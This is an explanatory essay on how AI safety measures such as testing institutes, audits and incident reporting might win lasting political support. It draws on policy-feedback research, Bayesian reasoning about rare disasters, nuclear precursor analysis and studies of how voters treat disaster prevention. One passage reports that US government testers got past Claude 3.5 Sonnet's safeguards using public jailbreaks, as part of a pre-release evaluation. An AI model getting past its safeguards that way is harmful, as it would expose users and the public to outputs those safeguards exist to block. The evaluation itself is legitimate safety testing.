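# Building political support for AI safety measures through evidence of impact

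## What a constituency is and what counts as evidence of impact

AI safety measures are steps that governments take, or pay others to take, to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm. Government testing institutes examine AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025. In audits, outsiders check whether a company does what the law or its own safety policy requires. Incident reporting schemes collect accounts of failures and near misses so others can learn from them. Safety research grants pay academics and non-profit groups to work on problems that companies may neglect.

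When any of these measures works, the main result is that something bad doesn't happen. Governments still have to fund it every year, and a measure that only one party likes may not last when another takes power. Some hope that evidence that testing or auditing reduces harm would give politicians in every party a reason to fund it. Political scientists who study why programmes last have mostly examined who benefits from a programme and whether those people notice, rather than evidence that it works.

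### Who makes up a constituency

In everyday speech a constituency is a voting district, but people who study public policy also use the word for the legislators, officials, organisations and voters who will spend effort to create, fund or defend a measure. Someone who tells a pollster that AI testing sounds sensible, but does nothing when a government abolishes it, is not part of its constituency.

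The members of a constituency do different work. Legislators sponsor bills and vote money. The Brookings commentary *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) recounts that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the House of Representatives' AI task force, tried with other members in 2024 to establish and fund the American institute through an appropriations bill. In February 2025 he pledged to reintroduce legislation giving it a basis in statute. Agencies run the measure, and their staff usually know it best and have jobs at stake. Organised groups lobby. The American institute gathered a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups that might lobby for it, but joining a consortium is weak evidence that a member would fight for the institute's budget. Voters can reward or punish all of these groups if they are paying attention.

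In the US Congress, an authorisation is a law that establishes or continues an agency or programme and sets its powers, but it provides no money by itself (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). An appropriation is the separate law, normally annual, that lets the agency spend. Only the two chambers' own rules call for authorisation first, so Congress can choose to fund a programme that has none. A constituency in Washington therefore has to win both an authorisation and an appropriation, and it has to win the appropriation again every year. In March 2025 the American institute still existed on a temporary basis inside the Commerce Department, and Brookings urged Congress to authorise it permanently.

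### From staff hired to harms avoided

The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, separates a programme's inputs (its staff and resources) from its outputs (the products or services it delivers) and its outcomes (the results of those products and services). For a testing institute, the researchers it hires are an input and the models it tests are an output. An early outcome is a company fixing a flaw that the testers found. A later outcome, and the one people care about, is that fewer people suffer harm.

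Impact is narrower than outcome. A programme's impact is the difference it makes to an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). GAO's *Performance Measurement and Evaluation*, a 2005 glossary, describes evaluations that estimate the counterfactual to find a programme's net impact. The counterfactual can only be estimated, because nobody can observe it. SQW's *Maradona, the Magenta Book and the counterfactual*, a consultancy's blog post, gives the example of a business that takes part in a government support programme and then grows. Without the programme, the business might still have grown, because it found another route to growth or because the market picked up.

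Attribution means showing that a particular measure caused an outcome. Evaluators have to rule out any other possible cause, which the glossary of the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* calls an "alternative explanation".

Impact quickly becomes harder to show as we move from outputs to outcomes to harms avoided. In November 2024 the American institute published an evaluation of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. According to Brookings, the testers got around the model's safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks" (methods of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse). The evaluation is an output, and a good one. If Anthropic had tightened the safeguards in response, that would have been an early outcome, but attributing it to the institute would need more evidence, because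 Anthropic could have found the public jailbreaks itself. Showing that the change avoided harm would be harder still. Brookings cites a 2024 study by RAND, a research organisation, which gave some evidence that the language models of the time made it no easier for unskilled attackers to build biological or chemical weapons than the internet alone. If so, tightening the safeguards against such requests on a 2024 model may have prevented little or no harm of that kind, however good the testing was. The same fix could prevent far more harm in a more capable model.

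Measurement usually stops well before this point. The AI Security Institute's public description of itself lists its inputs: more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing resources. It also lists outputs, including tests of leading models before release, free evaluation software and more than £15 million in research grants. It gives no figure for flaws fixed or harms avoided.

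This is normal for government programmes. The 2011 revision of GAO's glossary, *Performance Measurement and Evaluation*, noted that most federal agencies tracked performance measures but that few seemed to evaluate their programmes' impact regularly. Programmes that produce information are a closer comparison for AI testing, since an institute that finds a flaw still depends on someone else to act on it. GAO's 2002 report *Program Evaluation* examined five such programmes and found that they assessed mainly their short-term and intermediate effects. For a testing institute, that would mean counting the flaws that get fixed, which is a reasonable goal and more than AISI's description offers.

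### How programmes gain defenders

In 1935 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, writing about tariffs, observed that "new policies create a new politics". Political scientists now call this idea policy feedback. Once a policy is in place, it creates groups that defend or attack it, and those groups affect what governments can do next.

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) describes two ways this happens. Policies give people resources and incentives, and they influence how people understand their own interests and the government's part in them. Benefits, which Pierson calls "spoils", give recipients a reason to organise. Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's history of pensions for American Civil War veterans, who organised to demand better benefits after Congress had already made the pensions more generous. In Sweden, unions administered the unemployment funds, which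 gave workers a personal reason to join a union and helped the labour movement grow powerful. On this account, interest groups often seem to form after a policy is adopted, rather than forming first to demand it. Proof of impact is secondary, because recipients such as the veterans could tell without an evaluation whether they had received their benefits.

The political scientist Andrea Campbell gives the most detailed account of this for Social Security, the American public pension. Older Americans were once the least active age group in politics. In *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, Campbell argues that the programme changed this by giving them income and free time, a visible stake in what government does, and a shared identity that parties and lobby groups could appeal to. In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to cut benefits for early retirees and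 delay cost-of-living increases. Pensioners wrote to Congress in large numbers, and the proposals soon failed.

That account would also fit if retired people simply had more time for politics. The pattern by income is better evidence. Political activity normally rises with income, but *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell, 2002) found that activity about Social Security falls as income rises, most clearly for writing letters to officials. The poorest two-fifths of older Americans drew over 80% of their income from the programme in 1992, compared with 18% for the richest fifth, so the people who depended on it most were also the most active in defending it. In a 1981 survey, 81% of people aged 65 and over said they followed news of Social Security closely, compared with 54% of younger adults.

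The G.I. Bill, which paid for the education of veterans after the Second World War, is a second standard case. Mettler (2002), in *Bringing the State Back In to Civic Engagement*, concluded from surveys and interviews that its educational benefits raised veterans' participation in civic and political life. Her later summary, *How the G.I. Bill Built the Middle Class and Enhanced Democracy*, reports that veterans who used the education and training benefits took part in 50 percent more civic associations than veterans who did not. Some of that gap might reflect ambition the veterans had before they enrolled. The evidence also concerns citizenship in general, so it doesn't show that veterans fought to keep this particular programme.

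Many programmes never acquire defenders. *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell, 2012) reviewed the research and found that several features seem to matter, including the size and duration of benefits, whether recipients can see them and trace them to government, and whether recipients can find one another. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives American workers 12 weeks of unpaid leave to recover from illness or care for relatives, but few can afford to take it, and no constituency formed to expand it. Model Cities, an anti-poverty programme of the 1960s, spread its money too thinly to build support and ended quietly.

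Campbell's most suggestive example for AI safety is a pair of changes to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. In the late 1980s Congress capped what patients could pay out of pocket for catastrophic illness. Few pensioners would ever face such costs. They could not see how they would benefit, and they successfully lobbied for repeal. In 2003 Congress added cover for prescription drugs, which more than 80% of pensioners take, and a constituency formed to protect the benefit. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners had to pay for the catastrophic cover themselves, through higher premiums and a surtax on the better-off, many of whom already had private insurance, while general taxes paid for most of the drug benefit.

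### Why AI safety measures start at a disadvantage

AI safety measures score badly on Campbell's list. Their intended beneficiaries are diffuse, since nearly everyone gets a slightly lower chance of harm. A person whose hospital did not suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack last year has no way of knowing that a tester in London helped prevent one. Such harms are also rare, so a year without one is little evidence that the measures worked. These beneficiaries cannot find one another, and they have nothing specific to write to Congress about.

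Each measure does have some identifiable direct beneficiaries. Research grants go to named laboratories, whose staff will notice if the money stops. A legal duty to commission audits would create business for auditors. Incident reporting might interest people whom an AI system has already harmed. Testing could serve companies that buy AI products. Brookings makes this point by comparing the institute's work with the government's tests of facial recognition software, which let customers compare products by accuracy. These groups are small compared with pensioners, and what they want may differ from what the public needs. For example, a researcher has reason to defend a grant whether or not the research makes anyone safer.

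The costs, by contrast, fall on a few AI developers who can see them clearly. Pierson stresses that policies mobilise opponents too. The American regulatory laws of the early 1970s covered many industries at once, which made executives more aware of their common interests and led them to form or revive organisations such as the Business Roundtable. He also describes how a government can come to depend on information and skilled people that an interest group controls, which gives the group more influence. Testing institutes that rely on companies for early access to models seem exposed to this kind of dependence, which may make them reluctant to publish findings that would embarrass a company.

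None of this makes failure certain. Pierson called the evidence on interest groups illustrative and said nobody knew how common these effects were. Nearly two decades later, Campbell still found it hard to separate the effects of programmes from prior differences between the people who use them. Most of her cases also involve pensions, health insurance and welfare, which all give people something.

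### The case that results earn money

Evidence-based policymaking rests on the idea that governments should find out which programmes work and fund those. The political argument for it is that parties disagree about what government should do but share an interest in not wasting money, so a programme with demonstrated results can appeal to both. *Can Government Play Moneyball?* (Orszag and Bridgeland, 2013), written jointly by former officials of the Obama and George W. Bush administrations, argues for basing spending on evidence. By their rough calculation, less than $1 in every $100 of federal spending had even basic evidence behind it.

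The movement has had success across party lines. Abraham (2017), in *The Promise of Evidence-Based Policymaking*, presented the findings of a federal commission she had chaired. Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Patty Murray, a Democratic senator, had co-sponsored the law that created it, on the understanding that better evidence would improve decisions about budgets and about authorising and reforming programmes. Congress later passed the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which, according to GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), aimed to strengthen the government's efforts to build evidence. Brookings' *Strengthening results-focused government* said both Democrats and Republicans had championed the agenda despite gridlock elsewhere.

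Britain has a similar doctrine. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the government's guide to evaluation, calls for evaluations to establish what effects a measure has, for whom and why, and estimate its impact and cost-effectiveness. The Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) presents the guide to officials as a way to ensure taxpayers' money is well spent. The new edition covers social costs and benefits that can't be given a monetary value in more detail, which should help measures whose benefit is safety.

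These laws and guides show that both parties support producing evidence. They don't show that a good evaluation protects a particular programme's budget, and some of the movement's own material casts some doubt on that. If Orszag and Bridgeland's figure was even roughly right, nearly all federal spending had survived without evidence, presumably because it had other sources of support. Political interest can also lead to evaluation rather than result from it. GAO found in 2002 that congressional interest was key to starting most of the evaluations it examined, so a programme may need politicians who care about it before anyone pays to measure its impact.

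Evidence might still help to build a constituency indirectly, by making a benefit visible to the people who receive it. Campbell cites a study in which Americans who received statements of their own future Social Security pensions knew more about the programme and had more confidence in it than people who did not. An AI testing institute would have to find an equivalent for people who, if all goes well, will never learn which harms it prevented.

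## Why a disaster that does not happen proves little

People usually judge whether a safety programme works by looking at its record. If the programme is meant to prevent a rare disaster, that record is mostly years in which nothing happened. Most of those years would have been quiet anyway, so people can learn little from them about whether the programme works.

### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a certain disaster each year, and a programme, if it works, cuts this to 1%. An observer starts with a 50% belief that the programme works, or odds of 1 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence, the observer multiplies these odds by the probability of what happened if the programme works, divided by its probability if the programme doesn't. A year without the disaster has a 99% chance if the programme works and a 98%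 chance if it doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. A disaster has a 1% chance if the programme works and a 2% chance if it doesn't, so it halves the odds.

| What the observer sees | Belief that the programme works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| One quiet year | 50.3% |
| Ten quiet years | 52.5% |
| 290 quiet years | 95% |
| One disaster | 33% |

It would take about 68 quiet years to make up for one disaster.

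A year without a rare disaster is weak evidence that the programme works, because such a year is close to 100% likely with or without even a very good programme. A disaster is stronger evidence against the programme, because it is twice as likely if the programme does not work. If the disaster were ten times rarer, so that the programme cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, a quiet year would multiply the odds that the programme works by only 1.001, while a disaster would still halve them.

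These changes in belief are fair to the programme because they cancel out on average. At the start, the observer expects a quiet year with 98.5% probability, which would raise their belief that the programme works by a quarter of a percentage point, and a disaster with 1.5% probability, which would lower it by nearly 17 points. The political effects are unlikely to cancel out, though. A programme that works exactly as promised still has nearly a 10% chance of at least one disaster in its first decade, and its defenders would then have to explain why it failed. In the other 90% of cases, ten quiet years would raise the observer's belief by two and a half points.

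So far the observer has assumed that the danger is real, but many people won't, particularly with a new technology. Suppose the observer also considers a third possibility, that the risk is only 0.1% a year with or without the programme, and gives each of the three a one-third chance. After ten quiet years, the probability that the danger is real and the programme works is still 33%. The probability that there was never much danger has risen to 37%, and after fifty quiet years it reaches nearly 50%. A long quiet period is therefore better evidence for people who want to close the programme than for those who want to keep it. This seems to be the more serious problem for AI safety measures, because people still disagree widely about how large the danger is.

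### How long a proof would take

Doctors face a similar problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defines the general problem as estimating the probability of an event that could happen but has not yet occurred in the data. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a simple formula for this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Others call it the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, and n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

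If the yearly risk of a disaster is p, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on the risk is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher risk would make such a long quiet run even less likely. For small p, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Showing in this way that a yearly risk is no higher than 1% therefore takes about 300 quiet years. Ten years is too short for the shortcut, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 26%, so ten quiet years don't rule out a one-in-four chance of disaster each year.

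Hardly anyone would take the 26% seriously as an estimate, and statisticians have criticised the rule for this kind of pessimism. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such probabilities compounds the pessimism, and that comparisons between treatments can become incoherent. For example, the rule assigns a limit of 6% to a programme with 50 quiet years and 1% to a programme with 300, although neither has had a disaster. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from a prior (a probability that sums up everything else known about the risk) and stating it openly, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". This seems right as statistics, but it is less help in winning support from more than one party. Ten quiet years will barely change anyone's estimate, so two parties that disagree about the danger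 at the start of the decade will still disagree at the end.

Even 300 quiet years would only put a limit on the risk with the programme in place. They would not establish how high the risk would have been without it. For that, researchers need a comparison group, so suppose they could follow some countries that have the programme and some that don't. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of country-years they would need in each group:

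n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that the study would have a one-in-twenty chance of finding an effect if the programme had none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the study would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect if the programme halved the risk. With 100 countries in each group, the study would take 23 years, during which about 46 disasters would occur in the countries without the programme and 23 in the countries with it. The study would need roughly this many disasters because they provide nearly all the information.

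These figures are optimistic. They assume that the countries are alike except for the programme, but countries that adopt safety programmes probably differ from those that don't. They also assume that disasters in different countries are independent. If companies sell the same AI model everywhere, one flaw could cause harm in a hundred countries in the same week, and the researchers would learn about only one failure.

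### Counting events that could have led to a disaster

Disasters are rare in nuclear power and aviation, so safety analysts also study precursors, the smaller and more frequent events that could have led to one. *The fair reward problem* (2019), a paper about separating merit from luck, describes precursors as partly completed accident sequences. A near miss is a sequence that came close to completion.

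The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied accident precursors for decades. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review group recommended in 1978 that the commission analyse precursors as they appeared. NRC set up its precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor core and an official inquiry called for a systematic study of operating experience across the industry.

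Power companies must report certain failures and unplanned shutdowns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Reviewers at a national laboratory compare each report with a list of criteria, such as the loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency pump, and discard about 85% of the reports. NRC analysts then estimate how close the plant came to core damage in each remaining event. When an event needs detailed analysis, they adjust a computer model of that plant to match what happened and use it to calculate the probability that core damage would have followed.

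The models use event trees, which begin with something going wrong, such as a storm that cuts the plant off from the electricity grid, and fork at each safeguard that might work or fail. Analysts calculate the probabilities at each fork using fault trees, which show the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that would disable the safeguard. They multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in core damage, then add the results. Suppose the storm hits while one of two emergency generators is away for repair. If the other fails to start one time in 50, and the operators fail to restore power soon enough one time in 20, the probability of core damage given the storm is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000.

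In most cases, NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million. It calls an event "significant" if the probability is at least 1 in 1,000, and reports such events to Congress. NRC gave one of the highest ratings on its list, 40%, to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The most recent event on the list was in 2002, when inspectors found cracks and other damage in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. NRC put the probability for that event at 0.6%.

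The same method makes the imaginary programme much easier to judge. Suppose the country has 40 precursors a year, each with a 1-in-2,000 chance of becoming a disaster, which gives the original yearly risk of 2%. A programme that works cuts the number of precursors to 20 and the risk to 1%. If precursors occur independently, the difference between the two yearly counts has a standard error of about √(40 + 20), or 7.7. The fall of 20 is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. One year of data from before the programme and one from after may be enough to detect the effect. The comparison between countries needed a similar number of events, but they had to be disasters (46 and 23) rather than precursors.

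NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) identified 10 precursors in 2024 and 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. At about seven a year, detecting a halving with 80% power would take about six years of data before the change and six years after it. As a safety programme reduces the number of precursors, further reductions become harder to demonstrate.

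Two of the 74 precursors also accounted for about 65% of the total estimated risk. A programme that eliminated half of the other 72 would cut the number of precursors nearly in half but the risk by less than a fifth.

The report found no statistically significant trend in the overall rate of precursors (p = 0.6). The NRC concluded that its oversight and the industry's risk management remain effective, but this goes further than the evidence. The data are consistent with effective oversight, but they would look the same if the companies had kept their plants safe for their own reasons. A test on so few events can also miss a real change. Emergency diesel generators were involved in 16 precursors in the latest three years, which ties the record, but the trend test on that group was not significant either.

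The weakest point of the method is the estimated chance that a precursor becomes a disaster, 1 in 2,000 in the example. Analysts can count precursors, but they can check this estimate directly only by waiting for disasters, so they have to rely on their models. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared such analyses with history. It counted three to five core damage events in roughly 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of nuclear power worldwide, and concluded that the frequency of nuclear events costing more than a billion dollars had been underestimated by a factor of about 100. Models can also leave out whole causes of accidents, such as internal fires like the one at Browns Ferry. Most of the NRC's plant models do not include internal fires, internal floods or both, and analysts have to assess the missing hazards separately, with rougher methods.

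If the estimated link between precursors and disasters is wrong by the same factor before and after the programme starts, halving the precursors still halves the risk, and only the estimate of how many disasters the programme avoided is wrong. The problem is worse if the programme changes the link itself. Inspectors might get plants to fix the faults that are easy to find but leave the most dangerous ones in place. Staff might also report fewer precursors, so the recorded number would fall while the danger stayed the same. The NRC has some protection against under-reporting because the law requires companies to report.

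*The fair reward problem* notes that nuclear power, unlike most sectors, has mature and detailed models of individual plants. AI tests and incident reports might serve as precursors, but there seems to be no comparable model of the steps from one of them to a catastrophe.

Precursors give an agency something to report to politicians. For example, NRC's budget justification to Congress includes preventing precursors of high safety significance as a performance goal. But the most serious events have also been absent from recent records. NRC's 2024 list has no significant precursor after 2002, and its report on abnormal occurrences in fiscal 2025 had no qualifying event at a commercial nuclear plant.

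### Why voters might punish an official who spends more

Most voters will never read a precursor report. They can see roughly what a government spends on prevention and whether a disaster happens, but the outcome is nearly useless for judging the spending. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) use a formal model to study what rational voters would do in this position.

Gailmard and Patty model politicians, who decide how much to spend on preventing disasters, and voters, who decide whether to re-elect them. Prevention costs money now and brings benefits over time. Politicians know their own motives, but voters don't. In the equilibrium they describe, voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

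A simplified version with invented numbers shows how distrust can produce this result. Suppose 80% of politicians care only about the public, and the other 20% also profit from prevention spending, perhaps because the contracts go to their friends. The public-spirited politicians would propose a large programme only when the danger was serious, say one time in five, while the self-serving ones would propose it every time. Voters can't tell how serious the danger is, so when they see a large programme, they put the probability that a public-spirited politician proposed it at 0.16/(0.16 + 0.20), or 44%. A challenger drawn from the same pool has an 80% chance of being public-spirited, so the voters prefer the challenger.

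Politicians can anticipate that voters will be suspicious of high spending, because self-serving politicians have the most to gain from it. A public-spirited incumbent who wants to stay in office will therefore spend little even when the danger is serious, and a self-serving incumbent will spend little in order to look public-spirited. Since both spend little, voters learn nothing about motives from low spending and have no reason to replace anyone, even though they know that spending will sometimes be too low.

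The result assumes that some politicians can gain from prevention spending apart from any good it does, and that voters cannot tell which ones. It also assumes that voters cannot check whether the spending was needed, which is plausible because they learn little from years without a disaster. Politicians must also care enough about re-election to give up spending they would otherwise choose. If voters thought that self-serving politicians preferred to spend the money elsewhere, heavy spending on prevention would suggest that a politician was not self-serving, and the result would reverse.

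Gailmard and Patty say that their equilibrium fits some of the main findings of research on voting and disaster prevention, which includes the election data in Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). A theory in which voters are short-sighted could fit many of the same findings. Election results after disasters may not show which theory is right either. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels take the punishment of incumbents for events outside their control as a sign that voters are poor at assigning credit and blame. In response, *Learning about Voter Rationality* presents a model in which a disaster changes what voters can learn about the incumbent. This usually changes how they vote, even if they are fully rational and don't blame the incumbent for the disaster.

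The kind of evidence that would build support depends on which theory is right. Short-sighted voters might need to hear that prevention is worth the money. The voters in Gailmard and Patty's model already know that they are getting too little prevention, so a general study of its value would not change their behaviour. They cannot tell whether a particular politician's programme responds to a real need. In the simplified version of the model, if voters could confirm that the danger was serious, both kinds of politician would propose the programme, and proposing it would no longer count against anyone. But the confirmation would have to come from someone the voters trust more than the politician, and an agency's favourable report on its own oversight may not be enough.

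## Whether voters reward prevention

In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters keep re-electing politicians who spend too little on prevention. Natural disasters offer the best chance to see what real voters do, because they strike some part of the United States every year and the federal government spends money both on preparing for them and on helping the victims. Researchers who compared this spending with election results reached nearly the opposite conclusion from those who asked people what they want.

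### How counties voted

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, the economist Andrew Healy and the political economist Neil Malhotra combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for the 3,141 counties of the United States. They left out Alaska, which doesn't report results by county. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control works and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 dollars. Disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year.

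Healy and Malhotra used county fixed effects, which remove anything about a county that stayed the same over the five elections, because places that flood often may also vote differently for unrelated reasons. Year fixed effects remove anything that moved the whole country at once, such as a recession. They could then test whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when it had received more disaster money than usual in the previous three years. They also controlled for disaster damage and for the party's vote share in the county at the last election.

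Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a head gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote. Healy and Malhotra calculated that this amounted to one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Spending on disaster preparedness had no significant effect on the vote.

The failure to detect an effect doesn't seem to be due to a lack of data. The estimate and its standard error imply a 95% confidence interval for the same increase in preparedness spending that runs from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.1. Even the top of that range is far below the gain from relief. This range does involve some extrapolation, since only 35% of the observations had any preparedness spending.

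Healy and Malhotra could detect only rewards that differed between counties. If voters everywhere gave a president credit for a national programme, the year fixed effects would absorb that credit. A similar study could therefore show little about whether voters reward an AI testing institute, which protects every county equally.

The estimate of how much voters reward relief may also be somewhat too high. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the last election. Healy and Malhotra controlled for that result, but if officials also sent more relief to places where support for the party was already growing, that growth would explain some of the link between relief and votes.

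### What a dollar of preparedness saved

Healy and Malhotra tested whether preparedness spending reduces damage, since voters would be right to ignore it if it didn't. They compared the damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, and estimated that a 1% increase in that spending reduced damage by 0.105%. Relief spending had no significant effect on later damage.

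To turn this into dollars, they used the average damage in an election cycle, $47.0 billion, and the average preparedness spending over two cycles, $670 million:

(0.00105 × $47.0 billion) / (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

So each dollar of preparedness avoided about $7.37 of damage in one election cycle. A levee goes on working after that, but it wears out, and people value a saving in the future less than the same saving today. Healy and Malhotra assumed that preparedness projects lose 6% of their value a year, a rate that other economists had estimated for capital in American manufacturing, and they discounted future savings at 4% a year. Over a four-year cycle, each round of savings is then worth about two-thirds as much as the one before. Adding up all the future rounds gives:

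$7.37 / (1.04⁴ × 1.06⁴ − 1) ≈ $15

The estimate is uncertain, mainly for these reasons:

- The standard error on the 0.105% implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the one-cycle saving. Preparedness pays for itself even at the bottom of that range.
- Counties tend to receive more preparedness money after a bad disaster, and damage would usually fall back to normal afterwards anyway. When Healy and Malhotra controlled for earlier damage and relief, their estimate fell from 0.134% to 0.106%. Other differences that they could not measure may remain.
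- The $15 is an average over projects that the government chose to fund. If it funds the most urgent projects first, as they acknowledge, the next dollar will save less.
- The regression used the logarithm of one plus spending per head. In a county that spends $1 a head, a 1% increase in spending raises this measure by only about half a percent, so the conversion to dollars probably makes preparedness look somewhat better than it was.
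- The calculation leaves out deaths and injuries, which makes preparedness look worse than it was.

Preparedness was probably a very good investment, even if the $15 estimate is too precise. Healy and Malhotra could estimate its effect because natural disasters are common. In 95% of their observations, at least one disaster had done $50,000 or more of damage in the county during the three years before the election. Few of the AI harms that most worry governments have a comparable record.

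Healy and Malhotra published their estimate in 2009, five years after the last election they studied, and few voters would have read it anyway. Their findings therefore don't show that voters saw good evidence of impact and ignored it.

### Why relief won votes and preparedness didn't

Healy and Malhotra suggested five possible explanations and tested what they could.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
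|---|---|---|
| Relief often goes to individuals, while preparedness mostly pays for things people share | Separate direct payments from collective spending | Only relief paid directly won votes. Too little preparedness money went to individuals to tell |
| Voters don't notice preparedness, partly because the news media don't cover it | See whether larger projects won votes | They didn't. Healy and Malhotra had no data on media coverage |
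| The benefits come after the president has left office, so the wrong person gets the credit | Look at projects begun and finished within one presidential term | No significant effect on votes |
| Voters can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations | None | Unknown |
| Voters care more about the present than the future | Look only at spending in the year before the election | Much the same as over three years |

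The result on direct payments is the most informative. Relief that was spent on shared purposes, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on votes, even though it came after a disaster. This fits Campbell's finding that programmes gain defenders when people can see a benefit and trace it to the government, as they can when they receive a cheque.

The test of shortsightedness is less convincing. It shows that voters didn't respond more strongly to recent spending than to spending two or three years old. But a voter who cares little about the future would ignore a new levee whichever year the government paid for it, so shortsightedness could still be the explanation.

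Voters may fail to reward prevention because they can't see what would have happened without it. This explanation is untested, but if it is correct, telling voters how much damage a levee had prevented might win some credit for the politician who funded it. Such evidence of impact would do little if voters reward only money that reaches them personally.

Some cases suggest that voters can respond to prevention when they notice it. In the late 1990s, through Project Impact, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with the involvement of local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' share of the presidential vote shifted 1.9 points more in their favour in the participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed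 in other ways.

The new Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001. On the same day, an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where the programme later received some of the credit for limiting the damage. The programme had local supporters, but their support and this apparent success came too late to save it.

A large disaster can also make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not directly protect. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as the top concern. The surveys asked different questions,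 so the true fall was probably smaller, but it still looks large.

### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". They had measured votes, however, and hadn't asked anyone about their preferences.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. A survey firm recruited both samples to match quotas rather than at random. The researchers explained the difference between disaster prevention and relief, warned that more spending might mean higher taxes, and asked which of the two should take priority. In the 2021 survey, 69% chose prevention, 20% chose relief, and the rest chose "other".

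Gilens and colleagues also found support for prevention in the groups where they expected it to be weakest. Large majorities of Trump voters, Republicans, people with little trust in government and people who saw no need to rely on experts put prevention ahead of relief. Most people in each group said the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like Covid-19, although the response to Covid had bitterly divided the parties.

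When Gilens and colleagues asked these groups about spending more on prevention, support fell just short of a majority. This figure is less encouraging than the 69%, but it is more relevant to an agency that wants new money from both parties, because people can prefer prevention to relief without wanting a bigger budget for it.

People sometimes invent an opinion when a survey asks for one, so Gilens and colleagues tested whether these preferences were real. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked people to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief. Those who mentioned prevention were more likely to favour it later in the survey.

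In another test, Gilens and colleagues gave everyone nine reasons to put prevention first and ten reasons to put relief first, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for prioritising prevention averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among people who had read both sets. For relief, the averages were 0.61 and 0.55. Counterarguments therefore slightly weakened support for both positions and left the gap between them almost unchanged. The levels of support are harder to interpret, because the two positions contradict each other and yet both averaged above one half. This suggests that some people agreed with whatever the survey had just put to them.

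Most people did not see the possibility that officials would waste or steal prevention money as a strong reason to prefer relief. This is some evidence against the distrust in Gailmard and Patty's model, but it isn't decisive, since a person can dismiss corruption as a general objection and still become suspicious when a particular governor proposes an expensive dam.

The pandemic was not the only reason people supported prevention. In 2023 they still put it first, for natural disasters as well as public health disasters, although support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points.

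### Whether experience or information changes minds

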